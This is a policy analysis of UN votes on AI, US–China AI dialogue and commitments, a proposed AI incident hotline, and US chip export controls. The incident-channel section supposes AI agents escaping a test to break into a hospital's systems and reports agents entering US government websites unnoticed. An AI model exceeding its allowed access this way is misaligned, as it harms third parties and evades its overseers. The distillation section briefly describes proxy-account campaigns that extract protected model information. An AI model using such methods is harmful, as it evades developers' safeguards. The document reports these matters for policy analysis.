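On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 experts. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine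 said it supported the panel but not the Russian nominee.

About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the result does not fully represent the membership. The United States did not have the support of its usual allies. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. The Group of 77 and China regretted the call for a vote, and China's delegate asked the experts to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

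Neither body can regulate anything, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies lead to. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988 to assess the science, and four years later they signed a climate treaty. A report on AI could likewise give other countries a shared case for strict laws, which American companies would have to obey when they did business there. But no treaty could bind the United States without its consent, and a government worried about a panel's conclusions can usually influence them more by taking part.

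More governments joined the United States in opposition in November 2026, when Russia brought a draft on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in civilian AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. The EU argued that Russia was trying to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before it had properly begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The other governments still support the panel, so their votes don't show that they now share Washington's view of the UN.

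Kommersant counts 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. China is not on that list, although the subject is very close to its own position, and neither outlet reports how it voted. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

### Military AI

Because the panel and the Dialogue are not allowed to discuss military AI, governments have dealt with it elsewhere. The General Assembly took up the subject only in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Before that, governments discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN.

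The best known of these is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a voluntary text. Both the United States and China endorsed the first, a call to action issued in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on keeping humans responsible for military AI. In the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

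At the UN, the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The General Assembly had arranged only three days of informal talks in Geneva and a written summary. The resolution had changed little, so the reversal came from the new administration in Washington. China was not among the ten countries that opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained.

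Governments divided differently in the vote on nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear forces. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own, and to voluntarily inform relevant forums, without prejudice to national security, of how they carry out those policies.

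The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, although the resolution's preamble takes note of their November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that statement by covering the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications and urging governments to publish their policies on it. A government could sincerely intend to keep humans in charge of launching and still refuse to discuss the rest of that system.

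None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the text. France, Britain, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India and Pakistan, like China, did not support it, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. A shared reluctance to discuss nuclear command systems is a likelier reason than Trump's dislike of global governance, which can't explain the pattern because France and Britain support the UN's panel on AI.

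The Assembly voted the same day on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It called on governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United States voted no and China abstained. An abstention commits the Chinese armed forces to no more than a no vote would, but it offends fewer of the developing countries whose support China seeks at the UN.

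Outside military affairs, both governments also stayed out of the September 2026 call for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The UN texts on AI that China has supported so far do not require its own developers or armed forces to change what they do.

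## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have published all three commitments, the last of which dates from the Biden administration. Since May 2026, American officials have described several other commitments, on subjects from testing to military decisions, that do not appear in the Chinese readouts. Neither government has agreed to limit the frontier models it builds or to build one jointly.

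### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Both governments' readouts included an agreement to hold official talks on AI, and according to the American one, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced systems. Neither readout contained a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that the presidents would make one.

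The two governments held one day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after taking six months to arrange them. Biden administration officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no joint statement, and that they would not negotiate over export controls, collaborate on technical work or take part in joint frontier research.

In Geneva, the American delegates explained how their government handled AI risks and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegates promoted the UN and objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry. The Americans had already refused the concession China most wanted.

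The two governments never held a second round. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China's account of his talks still promised one "at an appropriate time". Neither side has explained why it didn't happen, but timing was probably part of the reason. Biden had left the presidential race in July, and Chinese officials had little reason to negotiate with a team that would be gone by January. Relations were also poor. Beijing had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which showed that a dispute on another subject could stop a dialogue about dangerous technology.

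Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two men had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was mostly a change for China, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment. In May, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The Lima statement goes further than a promise to talk because it restricts what a government may do with AI. It still falls short of the third step on the ladder of commitment, agreed limits that each side can check, because neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still analyse radar signals or recommend targets, and a false report of incoming missiles from such a system might push a president towards launching.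 The presidents also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI in general, but did not define either word.

### The quiet year of 2025

Neither government announced any official talks on AI in 2025 after Trump returned to office that January. The presidents met once that year, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among promising fields for cooperation, along with money laundering, telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's fact sheet on the resulting deal covered tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans, but included no commitment on AI.

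Unofficial contacts continued. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day meeting in Beijing that same week, the eighth in a series. Former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors, among other subjects. Because nobody present can commit a government, such meetings let each side try out ideas at little risk, but their conclusions are not official positions.

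Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In that time, AI models went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks on their own, which made much of what the delegates had discussed in Geneva out of date.

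### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the second day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the US and Chinese delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", such as terrorists or criminals.

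Beijing did not respond until 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described this as confirmation of what Bessent had already disclosed, but Guo's statement did not mention a protocol.

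The protocol would have been the more demanding commitment. To keep a model from criminals, a developer has to protect its weights from theft, check who its customers are and watch for suspicious use. None of this works if the developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do. A serious protocol would have required China to reconsider open weights for its strongest models, which may help explain why Guo did not mention the protocol. The two sides may also not have finished discussing it.

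Chinese and American specialists reacted cautiously to the summit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the meeting had moved AI issues towards a more pragmatic approach. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

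Each side has also suggested that the other wants to talk because it is losing. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that by the summer, Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after the founding of WAICO in July. But the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months before WAICO's founding, which weakens the Chinese explanation. Bessent's explanation is harder to test, but China had accepted similar talks in 2023.

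As the next summit approached, China's Foreign Ministry was asked on 7 September about AI talks in the coming weeks and said only that the two sides were in communication (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

Those talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), an article about trade, covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks had taken place earlier under different officials.

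The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, and Berkowitz likewise reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel. Less than a week passed between this meeting and the presidents' announcement, so the negotiators can hardly have settled the details of how a channel would work.

### The Washington summit

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its fact sheet late on the 25th, and Beijing released its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the full Chinese text. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after trade and drug enforcement.

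The AI item covers a dialogue on risks and benefits (which the US calls the SI Dialogue), the date of its next exchange, and a communication channel for incidents. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first. The dialogue therefore began as part of a trade negotiation, and there is no sign that either side sent a mixed team of diplomats and technology officials, as both had to Geneva.

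According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also announced that the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of AI. Nothing in the Chinese list supports this, and China has contradicted it by continuing to write "AI", even when reporting on the dialogue. The name has no practical effect, but the claim is a useful test of the American accounts because anyone can check it.

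In a separate paragraph that does not mention AI, China announced that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reported that both governments promised to speed up this work. The memorandum could still matter for AI, since officers may need to explain quickly that a drone fired because of a software fault.

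According to the same report, the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more encouraged by the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management, which he thought could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. Whether this happens for AI depends on who does the work, and neither government named anyone to do it.

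When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Both governments soon treated the dialogue as a matter between two countries, though they disagreed about having a global system. Kratsios, as noted earlier, warned against letting the talks drift towards global governance. When a reporter asked Guo Jiakun on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

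Guo also called the dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase Beijing now uses for good relations as a whole. This link gives the talks political support while relations are good, but also gives Beijing a reason to suspend them if relations worsen. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan.

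### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In October the two sides discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of the next summit, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far. Its purpose, he said, was to protect both countries from dangers they have in common and to keep the two sides from misreading each other.

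Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep the technology under human control. This was a forecast, not an agreement, and he did not specify how much each side would reveal. American officials could share only public documents, such as the draft testing guidance that NIST published for comment later that month, or they could reveal far more, such as which dangerous abilities American testers had found in a particular model.

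Bessent was much more precise about trade in the same speech. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he listed more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans. The governments have created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage such matters. The AI commitments include no figures and, apart from the November exchange, no dates. This is partly because warnings are harder to quantify than purchases, but the governments could still have named an office or set a deadline for opening the channel.

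Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Chinese account by Xinhua. According to this account, Xi urged the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's security risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account records no new agreement on AI.

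#### "Minimum guardrails"

Trump described the meeting differently in an interview with NBC. He said that he and Xi had talked about SI and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". But he added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

That headline overstates what Trump said. In the remarks BigGo Finance quotes, he gave an opinion that he believed Xi shared, but committed neither government to anything. The guardrails could be a list of dangerous abilities that every developer should test for, a ban on certain military uses, or little more than the incident channel that already existed on paper.

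The remark is still notable because two months earlier Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails. He gave his APEC speech against robust regulation on the same day as the interview. The speech and the remark are compatible if he wants only a few light safeguards.

#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent reported a more specific agreement to CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes all of these versions.

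Some warships carry guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision would forbid this, but one covering only major operations would not. "Involved" could also mean very little. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets chosen by AI is involved in the decision, even without time to examine any of them.

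Bessent's account is plausible. The two countries had already accepted human control over nuclear launches at Lima, and he may have meant Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control. But Beijing had published the Lima agreement and had no obvious reason to hide another, so the absence of one from the Chinese readout suggests that the presidents discussed the principle without settling on a text. Their governments' recent votes do not support his account either. Less than a year earlier, the United States had opposed the UN resolution on autonomous weapons and China had not supported it.

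Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Which commitments appear in both accounts?

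The table compares what each government has published or its officials have said. The last column places each commitment on the ladder.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI (Woodside 2023, Beijing 2026) | Yes | Yes | Exchanging information |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima 2024) | Yes | Yes | A limit, but with no way to check it |
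| Protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (May 2026) | Reuters report on Bessent's interview | Not in the confirmation of 19 May | At most a common standard |
| SI Dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Yes, as "AI Dialogue" | Exchanging information |
| Next exchange in the dialogue | "By" November | "In" November | Exchanging information |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Exchanging information |
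| Calling AI "super intelligence" | White House | No, China writes "AI" | None |
| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | Bessent expects it | Not in the Shenzhen readout | Exchanging information |
| AI under human control | Bessent expects an exchange on it | Xi called for it | A shared aim with no defined limit |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump | Not in the Shenzhen readout | Impossible to place without a definition |
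| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen readout | A limit, but with no way to check it |

The commitments both governments published in 2026 are all on the lowest step. Exchanging testing methods would also start there, but could lead to common standards if experts found their procedures were already similar.

A claim made only by American officials may still be true. In May Bessent announced the intergovernmental talks five days before Beijing confirmed them. Confirmation can come late because American officials in this administration speak to television reporters soon after a meeting, while China publishes a prepared text and answers follow-up questions briefly or not at all. But Bessent's protocol on non-state actors dates from the same week in May and appears in neither government's September text, so it looks more like a proposal that was never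 adopted.

### How would the incident channel work?

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares it in its headline to a nuclear hotline. They have published only one sentence about it, and have much left to do to match the original hotline. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum that specified the teleprinters at each end, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit. Each government also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

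That sentence does not define an incident. The American proposal in New York covered threats to national security, while Bessent's version in November covered "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. Bessent's version includes accidents that don't threaten national security, such as a model leaking medical records, but it may exclude an attack by criminals using a model downloaded from abroad. If someone in a third country modifies a Chinese open-weights model and uses it to attack an American bank, China may reasonably reply that the model is no longer its own.

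A government can also only warn about incidents it knows of. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company would have to notice the break-in and then tell Washington. OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into US government websites in mid-2026, and the voluntary commitment that AI companies signed in September 2026 does not require them to tell Washington about such incidents. Chinese companies face stricter regulators, but Chinese officials may hesitate to report bad news to their superiors, let alone to the United States.

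Neither government has named the office that would decide to send a warning. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but the experts on how models fail are at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In China, the job could fall to the Cyberspace Administration, the Foreign Ministry or He Lifeng's team. A warning that has to pass through several offices could arrive after the damage is done, since an AI agent can act in seconds.

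The side receiving a warning must answer the call and decide whether to believe it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon requested a call with China's defence minister over an existing line, and Beijing declined. An AI warning may also be hard to believe. If Washington reports that the break-in at the hospital was an accident, Chinese officials will wonder whether it is covering up an intelligence operation. They may want logs or access to the model before they accept this, and no published text obliges either side to provide them.

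Even so, a simple channel could prevent mistaken retaliation. The victim of an AI accident, such as an unintended break-in, may be unable to tell it from a deliberate attack, and an early admission gives officials a reason to wait. The admission is more credible if it arrives before the victim discovers the break-in, because a spy would rarely announce an operation that nobody had noticed.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri points out that a warning system works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He thinks the obstacle is an American idea that has become official policy. Bessent's exchange on testing before release would also address this stage, but developers could ignore what the experts learned.

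### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. On 24 November Abiri still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round by early December.

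The Shenzhen summit may have been the November exchange. The Yonhap news agency, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), carried by Prokerala, took the September wording to refer to the presidents' meeting there, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Both texts provide for an "exchange" rather than a formal round of talks, so a short conversation between Trump and Xi would satisfy them. Such a conversation would not have allowed much discussion of testing methods, and Trump's admission that he and Xi never defined "minimum" suggests that they did not go into detail.

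The dialogue has so far consisted of part of a trade meeting and part of a summit, unless specialists also met in private, which the governments may announce later. In Geneva, by comparison, experts from several agencies on each side had a full day to discuss AI.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 leaders' summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club near Miami. China's September list said the presidents intended to attend each other's summits. Neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for the meeting. Washington has asked the G20 not to create bodies to oversee AI, so any new AI commitment between the two countries is more likely to come from the presidents' talks than from the summit's joint text.

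Trade will probably take up most of those talks. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the final tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were expected to depend on what happens in Miami, although BigGo Finance had reported that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to keep the truce. The truce expires in January 2027. The same officials have so far negotiated both trade and AI, so a new tariff dispute could stop the AI talks before the incident channel opens.

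## What does the United States share, and with whom?

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad, the latest in a series of export controls that began in October 2022. Allies have much better access. They can buy finished American technology, join American supply chains and, in a few cases, help test new models. But the United States has not publicly agreed to build a frontier model with any of them.

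### How the chip controls work

American companies need a government licence to export certain chips, and the Commerce Department decides which ones mainly by how fast they compute. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The department also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to keep manufacturers from avoiding the rules by selling several small chips instead of one large one.

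Officials also look at where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. Under a "presumption of denial" they almost always refuse, while under case-by-case review they may say yes. The controls cover chips made abroad with American technology, which is essential to the policy because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

The first version of the controls also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials relied too heavily on this speed, because manufacturers could understate it or make it adjustable after sale. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Nvidia sold China the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip at the time but had slower connections.

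The Biden administration closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Since then the strictest controls have covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Milder controls begin at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with fairly high performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370.

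CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions in the December 2024 update to US export controls for allies, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopt matching controls.

### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sorted countries into three groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies based in 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country, including Israel, India,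 Singapore and NATO members such as Poland, got a quota.

The Biden administration's quota for most countries was 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. A government could have its quota doubled by giving Washington security assurances. Companies that passed a security review could build far more, with each allowed to install 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H200s) in 2027. Commerce set these company limits to keep each company's cluster about 12 months, "or one generation", behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

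The rule also treated the 18 partners less favourably than the United States. An American company that used the rule's general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. The Commerce Department warned that exporting advanced models to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country still carried some risk of theft.

The rule contained the first American export control on model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used for his reporting requirement. Companies based in the 18 partner countries could receive these weights without a licence if they met security conditions, but applicants elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. The rule therefore allowed American developers to share frontier models with companies in partner countries but did not require them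 to do so.

This control also applied to models trained abroad on American chips, which would have made it difficult to set up an international laboratory outside the favoured group. Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggested as neutral ground, would have faced a quota on computing hardware. It would also have needed American permission to send the weights to the laboratory's members, such as India, and Washington would probably have refused. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have released a model publicly without a licence but would probably not have been allowed to send the same weights privately to a laboratory in Delhi.

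Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with Biden's rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the chip industry and American allies had both protested. The administration formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights. American export law no longer singles out the weights of frontier models, although controls on weapons and military uses still apply. Export law would now be less of an obstacle to an American developer sharing a model with an ally than it was under Biden's rule, and less of an obstacle than the developer's own interest in keeping the model secret.

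### Selling chips to China

Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. By August, officials had agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25%.

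The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Applications to export chips from the United States to China now get case-by-case review if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, and by Commerce's measure it is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. The seller must also meet several conditions:

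- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the seller must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

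According to the law firm Fenwick, the seller must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed to Commerce. This condition gives the US government some say over what a Chinese company does with a model it trained. On paper, the H200 licences involve more checking than anything the two governments have agreed in the SI Dialogue. However, they give China no equivalent checks on the United States. They also apply only to companies that want the chips, and Chinese orders have been low.

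Commerce said the change, which allowed sales of better chips to China, was needed to maintain American "technological superiority". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the thinking in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The theory is that a Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips is less likely to buy from Huawei. The 50% cap also keeps the United States ahead of China in the quantity of each chip, however many China wants to buy.

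### Rented chips

A company can train a model on rented chips. In 2009 the Commerce Department concluded that selling access to computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

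Washington dealt with purchases first. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for these chips wherever those companies operated. Some sellers may have been unsure about this after the diffusion rule lapsed. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* noted that the guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had.

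The rule of November 2026 extended US chip controls to renting. As Morrison Foerster explains, a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that operate as one are counted together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among several buildings. The rule also applies if the operator takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

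Most buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence for advanced chips, because the US Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The rule's stated aim is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The threshold fits that aim fairly well. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or do small experiments, but it could not train a frontier model in a foreign data centre without American permission, because leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

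The controls are also part of the wider bargaining with Beijing. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce had not restricted sales to Megaspeed sooner because Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump also said he understood both sides of the argument. If Trump was right about Lutnick's motive, Commerce delayed a security measure for diplomatic reasons.

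The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed Commerce to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore drafting limits on China's computing power while leading the SI Dialogue. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A government can consistently warn a rival about accidents while denying it chips. During the Cold War, Washington kept a hotline open with Moscow and restricted computer exports to it. Joint development would be much harder to combine with these rules, since Chinese staff would need to use the chips.

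### Accusations of distillation

Chip controls do little to stop a rival from learning from a finished model. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used techniques to get the models to reveal information their developers want to protect.

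Kratsios said the government would share information about these campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices for detection and defence. It would also explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He did not announce any sanctions. In June, NSPM-11 ordered security partnerships between agencies and AI companies.

China rejected the White House's accusation, and the White House did not publish the intelligence behind it. The most detailed public figures came from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a motive to stress the threat, because it competes with these companies and has lobbied for stricter chip controls. But it also has account records that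 outsiders lack, and its figures are specific enough to be taken seriously.

It is harder to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models do not match the performance of the originals, although they can come close on some tests at a much lower cost. A company that copies a model's answers also doesn't learn how the developer trained the model, and it still needs its own chips to go further. China's progress in AI is therefore poor evidence of how much distillation has contributed.

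The Biden administration's diffusion rule left access to models over the internet unrestricted, because officials saw it as a way for other countries to benefit from frontier AI without getting the weights. Measures against distillation restrict that same access, and they may affect customers in friendly countries too.

### What allies get

The United States mainly offers friendly countries AI products for sale. On 23 July 2025, the day his administration released the AI Action Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips, data centre equipment, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government selects some of these packages and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. All sales must still comply with export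 controls.

Trump's order presents the programme as a way to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, though buyers would depend on American suppliers instead. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios announced an effort to bring partner countries' technology companies into the packages. This gives some foreign companies a share of the business without involving them in training the frontier models at the centre of a package.

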